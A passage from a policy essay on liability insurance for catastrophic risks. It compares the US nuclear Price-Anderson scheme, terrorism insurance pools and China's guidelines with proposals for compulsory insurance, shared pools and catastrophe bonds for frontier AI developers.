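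The answers differ so much because a major release could do far more damage than the cap covers. If it did $200 billion of damage, roughly $184 billion would be above the cap.

| How often a reactor has a major release | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 190,000 years of operation | The NRC's risk models, if one meltdown in ten leads to a major release | $1 million per reactor per year |
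| Once in 10,000 years of operation | Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 years of operation worldwide | $18 million per reactor per year |

A large reactor produces around 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour at the lower accident frequency and a fifth of a cent at the higher one. Neither frequency is reliable. The higher figure seems unfair because American regulators would never have licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's. But 19 American reactors had the same basic design as those at Fukushima when the NRC wrote its report, and risk models tend to omit causes of accidents that nobody has foreseen.

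The act probably leaves victims of most accidents better off than unlimited liability would, which is a better argument for it than its low cost so far. A company that owns one plant might have $5 billion in assets. Without the act, victims of a $16 billion accident could collect that and perhaps $500 million from its insurers, after years in court, whereas the pool could eventually pay them in full.

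That justifies the pool but not the cap. Congress could keep the retrospective premiums and also make the company that had the accident pay what it could of any damages they don't cover. The cap is a subsidy in the economist's sense, though a small one by the lower estimates, and it benefits suppliers and investors as well as operators.

### Did insurers or regulators make plants safer?

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers have acted almost as a second regulator. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners. It has no competitor for liability cover, so it can inspect strictly without worrying about losing customers.

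Insurance premiums give reactor owners less reason to improve. A premium depends mainly on the reactor's size and location, which the owner can't change, though the plant's operating record also counts. Insurers hold about three quarters of each premium for ten years and then refund part of it. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so a plant with an excellent record gets no larger a share than one with a poor record.

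The retrospective premiums are an even weaker punishment. The owner of the reactor that melts down pays the same $158 million per reactor as every other owner. If it owns only one, the rest of the industry pays about 99% of the second layer. The owner's main fear is losing the plant. Three Mile Island's damaged reactor never ran again, and cleaning it up cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on the public's claims.

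The same arithmetic gives owners a strong reason to monitor safety at each other's plants. A few months after Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons from near misses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual through which the owners insure their own property, accepts only INPO members.

INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. It had warned the company's managers for years about poor discipline there. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO very effective, but its warnings to Peach Bottom's managers had little effect until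 the NRC closed the plant.

American plants became more reliable as unplanned shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. In those years the NRC tightened its rules, INPO began its inspections, and many owners came to earn more for each day a reactor ran. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not suffer, and may have improved, when plants moved from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices.

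Fukushima is a cleaner comparison, though only one case. TEPCO faced unlimited liability and still left its plant exposed to tsunamis. An NRC study later found that Japanese rules had not required operators to plan for a complete loss of power and apparently gave no guidance on tsunamis. In the United States, the NRC then ordered plants with similar reactors to install stronger vents and required the industry to keep more emergency equipment ready. American Nuclear Insurers followed events closely and briefed its members but didn't change its premiums.

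On this evidence, regulators set most of the standards, and the industry's mutual monitoring helped companies meet and sometimes exceed them. Trout accepts that insurance can't replace regulation, and lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation succeeded.

### What the scheme relies on

Price-Anderson can bill the whole nuclear industry because the industry is small, with 95 reactors in the pool at fewer than 60 sites. A single agency licenses the reactors, sets the retrospective premium and decides whether an accident was extraordinary. An owner can't secretly run an unlicensed reactor, and an owner that refused to pay its share would risk losing its licence.

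The scheme also depends on an accident that everyone can recognise. A major release has a date and a place, and instruments can trace where the radiation went. The scheme works poorly when these are missing. Most nuclear claims have come from workers and neighbours who blamed an illness or a fall in property values on years of ordinary operation. American Nuclear Insurers had spent $522 million by the end of 2018. About $371 million of that went on investigating and contesting claims, or nearly $2.50 for every dollar claimants received. That is almost three times the rate the Pearson Commission reported for ordinary injury claims.

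Finally, the owners have to be able to pay for one another's accidents. They run expensive plants that last for decades, so they are likely to still be in business when payment is due. But each reactor that closes permanently and leaves the pool reduces the available cover by up to $166 million, while the cost of the worst accident stays the same. The number of operating American reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

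A serious accident could also weaken every member at once. By May 2012 all of Japan's working reactors had stopped, most of them because they had shut down for routine inspections and then couldn't get permission to restart. If American regulators reacted the same way, each owner would owe $24.7 million a year per reactor while its reactors earned nothing.

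## Compulsory insurance and shared pools for AI

The nuclear scheme depends on a regulator that can make a small number of solvent companies pay for one another's accidents. Several proposals would create a similar scheme for AI. Most start with a duty to insure, so that there is money to collect when a developer can't pay, and then spread the losses that are too large for any one insurer to cover.

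A duty to insure does not by itself help the victims of residual harm. Under negligence, the hospital patient would still get nothing even if every developer had to carry a $2 billion policy. To help her, a law would have to combine the duty with strict liability.

### Which firms would have to insure

Trout's 2024 paper proposes making the developer alone liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable without fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance for that liability. A statute might define these occurrences by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the damage to critical infrastructure.

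Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets. Victims would then lose little from the cap, since a bankrupt company couldn't have paid more anyway. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only lead them to reduce their activity. But under Shavell's model, a developer should reduce its activity when its remaining errors are too expensive for anyone to remove, so this argument for a cap is weaker than it seems.

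The scheme would not cover the patient harmed by a missing "not", because a $200,000 loss is not catastrophic. It might cover the $2 billion loss from the shared fault, depending on the threshold.

In the 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout compares two versions of the duty to insure. The broad and shallow version would apply to many developers and deployers and to many kinds of harm, with policies of around $100 million and many exclusions. The narrow and deep version would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and couldn't buy it from their own captive insurers.

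Trout prefers the narrow duty because it should prevent more harm. However, it would provide less compensation. If the law also made developers strictly liable, a $100 million policy would cover five years of isolated errors in the worked example, while the narrow duty would cover none of them. A large developer could pay for those errors out of income, so the broad duty would matter most for small firms, such as the start-up with $80,000 in the bank. A legislature could reasonably impose both duties.

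### When nobody will sell the cover

Insurers told Trout they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. Ordinary liability policies for technology companies usually cost no more than 3% of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would offer a policy with a limit much above $500 million.

At 6%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million a year, or 12 cents a task, which happens to equal the earlier estimate of the cost of keeping $2 billion available for the shared fault. But if the law required a policy that no insurer sells, a developer would have to stop work, however safe its model was. The Expert Group warned in 2019 that compulsory insurance could become a ban in this way.

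The simplest remedy is to cap liability, which reduces the amount insurers must promise to cover. A cap costs the state nothing but leaves victims to bear any losses above it. If the law capped liability for the shared fault at $500 million, each of the 10,000 injured people would receive $50,000 of the $200,000 they had lost.

A pool keeps the total coverage large and divides it among more parties. Trout suggests that governments encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refuse, governments could require insurance companies to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Developers have a reason to choose the mutual, since it would return any surplus to them.

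The state can also sell reinsurance for losses above what the pool can pay. Trout wants the state to charge a risk-based premium, which would work like a tax on harm that nobody else will insure. Prediction markets might help set the premium, though Trout says they would first need considerable development.

### Guarantees, clubs and bonds

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that frontier AI developers pay for another developer's harms only when that developer goes bankrupt, and then only what it still owes its victims. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations. When an insurance company fails, the association bills the surviving insurers and uses the money to pay the failed company's claims, up to a limit.

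Shipowners have long shared losses among themselves. Most of the world's large merchant ships get their liability cover from 12 mutuals known as P&I (protection and indemnity) clubs. A club pays the first $10 million of a claim from its own funds. The clubs share the next $90 million and jointly buy reinsurance for larger claims. AI developers or hospitals could form such clubs by sector. A hospital club would know far more about discharge sheets than a general insurer, but if all its members used the same model, a fault in it would cause losses for all of them at once. The club would need reinsurance from outside the sector.

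Catastrophe bonds bring in investors who have no other connection with AI. They put up the whole sum at the start, which removes the risk that they can't pay later but makes the bonds expensive. If investors want the same extra 5% a year as before, a $500 million bond against the shared fault would cost $25 million a year plus $5 million for the expected loss, or 3 cents a task for a quarter of the cover. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in cyber insurance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Some economists hope that trading in the bonds would reveal how likely an AI disaster is, but investors know much less than the developer, and somebody would still have to assess the model before investors could price the bond sensibly.

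*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 AIUC study that found so much silent cover, combines several of these arrangements in layers. Ordinary insurers would pay first, an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds would add more, and the government would cover what remained. The report estimates that private money could cover disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that those above about $50 billion would be almost uninsurable without the state.

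CSIS proposes that Congress prepare such a scheme but start it only after a national incident database has collected some loss data. It cites the AIUC report for figures of roughly $500 million for the first layer and low tens of billions for the industry's pool. The AIUC report labels the proportions of its layers as illustrative, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates of how much coverage AI needs.

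Both documents cite Price-Anderson as a scheme in which the government pays after the industry. That was true in 1957, but Congress no longer promises a specific sum for an accident at a large reactor. Europe's nuclear treaties are a better precedent for adding public money to the industry's. Tran lists the treaties' minimum layers as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

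### A $2 billion fault in a layered scheme

Suppose ten developers each run a model like the one in the worked example and form a pool. A bad update to one model causes $2 billion of harm. That model's developer or its insurer pays a retention of $500 million. The pool covers the remaining $1.5 billion by billing each of the ten developers $150 million, including the one whose model failed.

With ten such models, each with a 1% chance of a fault each year, the pool would bill its members about once a decade. On average, each developer would pay the pool $15 million a year, or 1.5 cents a task, and its own retention would add half a cent. The total of 2 cents a task equals the expected harm. Insurance for the whole $2 billion would cost six times as much. The pool is cheaper because its members don't have to raise the money until after an accident.

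| What happens | Bill to the pool | Each paying member owes |
|---|---|---|
| One model has a fault | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| One model has a fault and three members are bankrupt | $1.5 billion | $214 million |
| Three models have the same fault | $4.5 billion | $450 million |
| All ten models have the same fault | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| One model causes a $100 billion disaster | $99.5 billion | $9.95 billion |

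A frontier developer could usually pay $150 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in its copyright settlement, and Trout noted in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. The $500 million retention may be harder to insure, since OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers at most $300 million.

All ten models could share a fault if their developers trained them on the same flawed data or used the same faulty software. The pool would not save the developers any money in that case, because each would pay its $500 million retention and another $1.5 billion to the pool, the same total it would have owed without one.

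A market crash could do similar damage by weakening the members' finances. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure might set off a collapse in AI investment. A developer that depends on investors' money would then owe its share just when it could not raise more. The richest companies could cover for the others after a fault that caused $2 billion in damage, but if only four of the ten could pay after a $100 billion disaster, each would owe nearly $25 billion. Trout doubts that any company today has more than $20 billion of insurance in total.

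It would help if developers paid some of the money in advance. If each deposited half of its $150 million as government bonds, and tying up that money cost it 5% a year, the deposit would add less than 0.4 cents to the cost of each task. The pool would then have $750 million that a crash in AI shares could not reduce.

The pool also weakens the incentive to take care. Releasing updates in stages costs $8 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm. In the pool, a developer that does this saves only $5 million on its retention and $1.5 million on its share of the bill, so it is $1.5 million better off skipping the stages. A retention of about $670 million would make staged releases worth their cost to the developer. With a smaller retention, the other nine members, who would save $13.5 million between them, have good reason to make staged releases a condition of membership.

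Friedman's rule keeps more of the incentive where the developer is rich:

| | The developer at fault pays | Each of the other nine pays |
|---|---|---|
| Layered pool | $650 million | $150 million |
| Friedman's rule, developer worth $500 million | $500 million, and it fails | $167 million |
| Friedman's rule, developer worth well over $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |

A developer that expects to pay the whole $2 billion will release its updates in stages without being told to. But victims of a financially weaker developer might have to wait for it to go bankrupt before the other developers owed them anything, whereas a layered pool could start paying once claims passed $500 million.

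### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that it would also prevent accidents. Trout argues that it would do so only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. The insurer can inspect developers, refuse to cover those that skip a precaution, require policyholders to bear part of each loss, or pay for safety research.

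Trout sees the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Frontier developers are racing for customers, and safety research by one helps rivals that paid nothing for it. An accident at one would also damage the reputation of all. Their founders tend to be optimists, who may barely think about a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. A premium makes them pay for that risk every year. Trout doesn't think inability to pay is the main problem for the richest companies, though it is for small ones.

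The best evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review, based on what had happened at reactors, found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, the study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have set those premiums with that accident in mind.

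Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't anticipated than with those they have. Life insurers plan for epidemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search for new threats systematically. That seems sensible, though it is hard to know how well a search has gone until a threat it missed appears.

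Sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff reply that an AI insurer can't see the risk it is supposed to control. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't evaluate the most advanced models at all. Developers restrict access to some of these models, and the strongest all score near the top of the public tests.

Trout and colleagues want governments to share summary scores from classified tests with insurers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing underwriting on traces of what agents do. AIUC already requires its customers to meet a standard, and outside testers check their compliance every quarter. Tests like these can catch an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, but they can't measure a failure rate of one in 10 million.

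Competition is the other difficulty, as it was in cyber insurance. Even an insurer that finds a cheap precaution may not profit from it, because a rival that didn't pay for the research can offer the insurer's now safer customers a lower price. This is why Trout wants a single insurer for frontier developers.

Under negligence law, a single insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's normal standard of care low, because courts often judge care by what the industry normally does. Trout accepts this and considers it another reason to prefer strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whatever the standard is.

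A mutual would avoid some of the conflict between insurer and customer, and it could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry's safety body does. But most American power companies had regional monopolies when they began inspecting each other's plants after Three Mile Island, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a thorough inspection would let a rival's engineers see how the next model works. I think this rivalry is the weakest point in the case for an AI mutual. The mutual would at least need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell its members.

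Trout concedes that insurers may only be able to set crude premiums, based on a company's sector and level of activity, and that such premiums affect how much AI a firm uses more than how carefully it uses it. This matters little for residual harm, because a careful developer's main remaining decision is how many tasks to run.

### What counts as one accident, and who decides

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The paper says it is comparing AI with civilian power stations, in reply to critics who objected that AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon, which a government controls centrally and which causes one distinct catastrophe. But CSIS points out that power stations differ from AI in much the same way, since they are few, closely watched and in known places.

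Who pays depends on how the law counts accidents. If it treats the shared fault as one accident, the retention covers $500 million and the pool covers $1.5 billion. If it treats each faulty discharge sheet as a separate accident, there are 10,000 accidents of $200,000 each, all far below the $500 million retention, so the pool pays nothing.

Courts have had to decide before whether linked losses count as one insured event or several. The World Trade Center's leaseholder had $3.55 billion of property insurance for each "occurrence", and argued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that two planes made two occurrences. Juries decided that the attacks were one occurrence under some insurers' wording and two under others', which put the maximum payment at about $4.6 billion. Counting occurrences will be harder when an update spreads through thousands of hospitals over several weeks.

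A law could group all injuries that come from the same fault in the same version of a model within, say, 90 days. That works for the discharge sheets. The grouping is less clear if half the hospitals had adapted the model to their own records, or if the previous version has the same fault. Harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot has no obvious date from which to count the 90 days. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident and how much cover each level of severity should get.

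Somebody then has to certify the event. The NRC does this for reactors, and the treasury secretary does it for American terrorism insurance. No agency has that role for AI. CSIS wants Congress to name one in advance and to define both the kind of model failure and the total loss that would trigger payment. It cites as a warning the drug company Merck, which lost about $1.4 billion to the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. Merck's insurers called the attack an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the last of them settled only in January 2024.

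An official with wide discretion could fail to certify an event that plainly deserved it. The NRC decided that even Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and the US Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. A safer rule would start payments automatically once valid claims from one fault exceeded the retention. Investigators would still need the developer's logs to establish that the claims had the same cause.

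### Who belongs to the pool

Membership in an AI pool would be harder to define than in a nuclear pool, because an AI developer can reach the frontier within a year, while a reactor can't join or leave the industry unnoticed. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that CSIS describes, would define large frontier developers as companies that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pool could use the same test to decide who must contribute. A company just below the threshold would then pay nothing, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger company's. A large company might also move a risky product into a smaller affiliate, so the law would need to count affiliates together.

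Equal shares would also be odd because developers differ so much in size. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If those three were among the ten members and the pool charged by use, they would each owe about $400 million of the $1.5 billion, and the other seven about $43 million each. This is fairer than charging every member $150 million, but it spreads the loss less widely. The faulty model would most likely belong to one of the three large providers, which would then pay over a quarter of the pool's bill.

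Open models are as hard to cover with a pool as with a no-fault fund. The pool could charge the larger hosts, which run these models for paying customers, but it would collect nothing from a clinic that runs a copy on its own computer. If the pool excluded that clinic's patients, they would get no compensation unless the clinic itself were liable and insured. I would make the clinic buy insurance, as drivers do, since it chose the model and knows how much it uses it. No clinic's policy could pay for a catastrophe, though, so the state would have to cover that or restrict the release of models able to cause one.

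Foreign developers are easier to reach if they sell a service. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance, and CSIS describes how the United States and its allies sharply reduced Iran's oil exports in 2012 by cutting off insurance for the tankers that carried them, without stopping any ships. A country could similarly require proof of insurance before a foreign company sold AI services to its residents. The requirement would work best in a large market. A developer might withdraw from a small country rather than comply, and no border check would stop residents there from downloading an open model from abroad.

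### Terrorism insurance in the United States and Britain

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or charged more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Airlines and builders needed insurance to satisfy their lenders, and some projects stopped until the government intervened.

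Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After a certified attack, each insurer pays its losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

Britain acted earlier, after Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the market. Insurers there own a mutual, Pool Re, and pay it premiums for the terrorism risk they pass on. Pool Re pays claims from its reserves. If they run out, the Treasury lends it the rest, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for that guarantee. Pool Re never needed the guarantee in its first thirty years. It also sold a £75 million catastrophe bond in 2019, so it already combines three of the layers proposed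 for AI.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Each insurer, up to a share of its premiums | Each insurer, up to a set amount |
| Who pays next | The government and the insurers, 80 to 20 | Pool Re's reserves and reinsurers |
| State's role | Pays its share directly | Lends money if the reserves run out |
| Charge before an attack | None | Premiums to Pool Re, and a fee to the Treasury |

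Trout and colleagues call the American scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. "Straight subsidy" is a little too harsh, because except after the very largest attacks, the Treasury must recover 140% of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance. But the surcharge applies to careful and careless policyholders alike, and it comes too late to influence what anybody did before the attack.

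This difference matters more for AI than for terrorism, because a developer decides how to train and test its model and how fast to release it, while the owner of an office tower can hire guards but has little control over whether terrorists attack. Under the American formula, the government would cover 80% of the $1.5 billion above the retention, or $1.2 billion. With a 1% chance of a fault each year, that guarantee is worth $12 million a year, or 1.2 cents a task, and the developer would get it free. Under the British approach, the developer would pay for it in advance, and could be charged less if it released its updates in stages.

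A free federal backstop would affect behaviour from the day it begins, because developers can take risks that somebody else has promised to cover. The 1.2 cents is a benefit to them even in the 99 years out of 100 when nothing happens. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers can cope with AI, since it would never pay out, but this is true only of the government's cash. Collecting data first, as CSIS advises, would help to set a price for the guarantee. Trout and colleagues add that a government that commits itself in advance can ask for something in return, such as security standards, disclosure or premiums, but would have much less to bargain with after a disaster.

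### China's guidelines

China is using insurance mainly to speed up the use of AI. According to a CSIS summary, its science ministry and three other agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology on 2 March 2026. The guidelines list AI as a priority industry, along with others such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and call for specialised policies and a national system of reserves. The first pilot zones are the regions around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The state-controlled insurer PICC has begun selling cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation.

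CSIS reports that technology insurance premiums in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. This growth came before the guidelines, and technology insurance covers far more than AI, so the figures are little help in judging whether the guidelines work.

A state-controlled insurer can supply cover that private companies refuse to sell, but it may charge too little if ministers want AI to spread quickly. That subsidy would be harder to see than Britain's guarantee, for which Pool Re pays an explicit fee. PICC's policies also cover a narrow set of harms. They might help a firm whose chatbot defamed somebody, but a patient injured by a faulty discharge sheet would need a policy that covered bodily injury and a law that made a careful hospital or developer liable.
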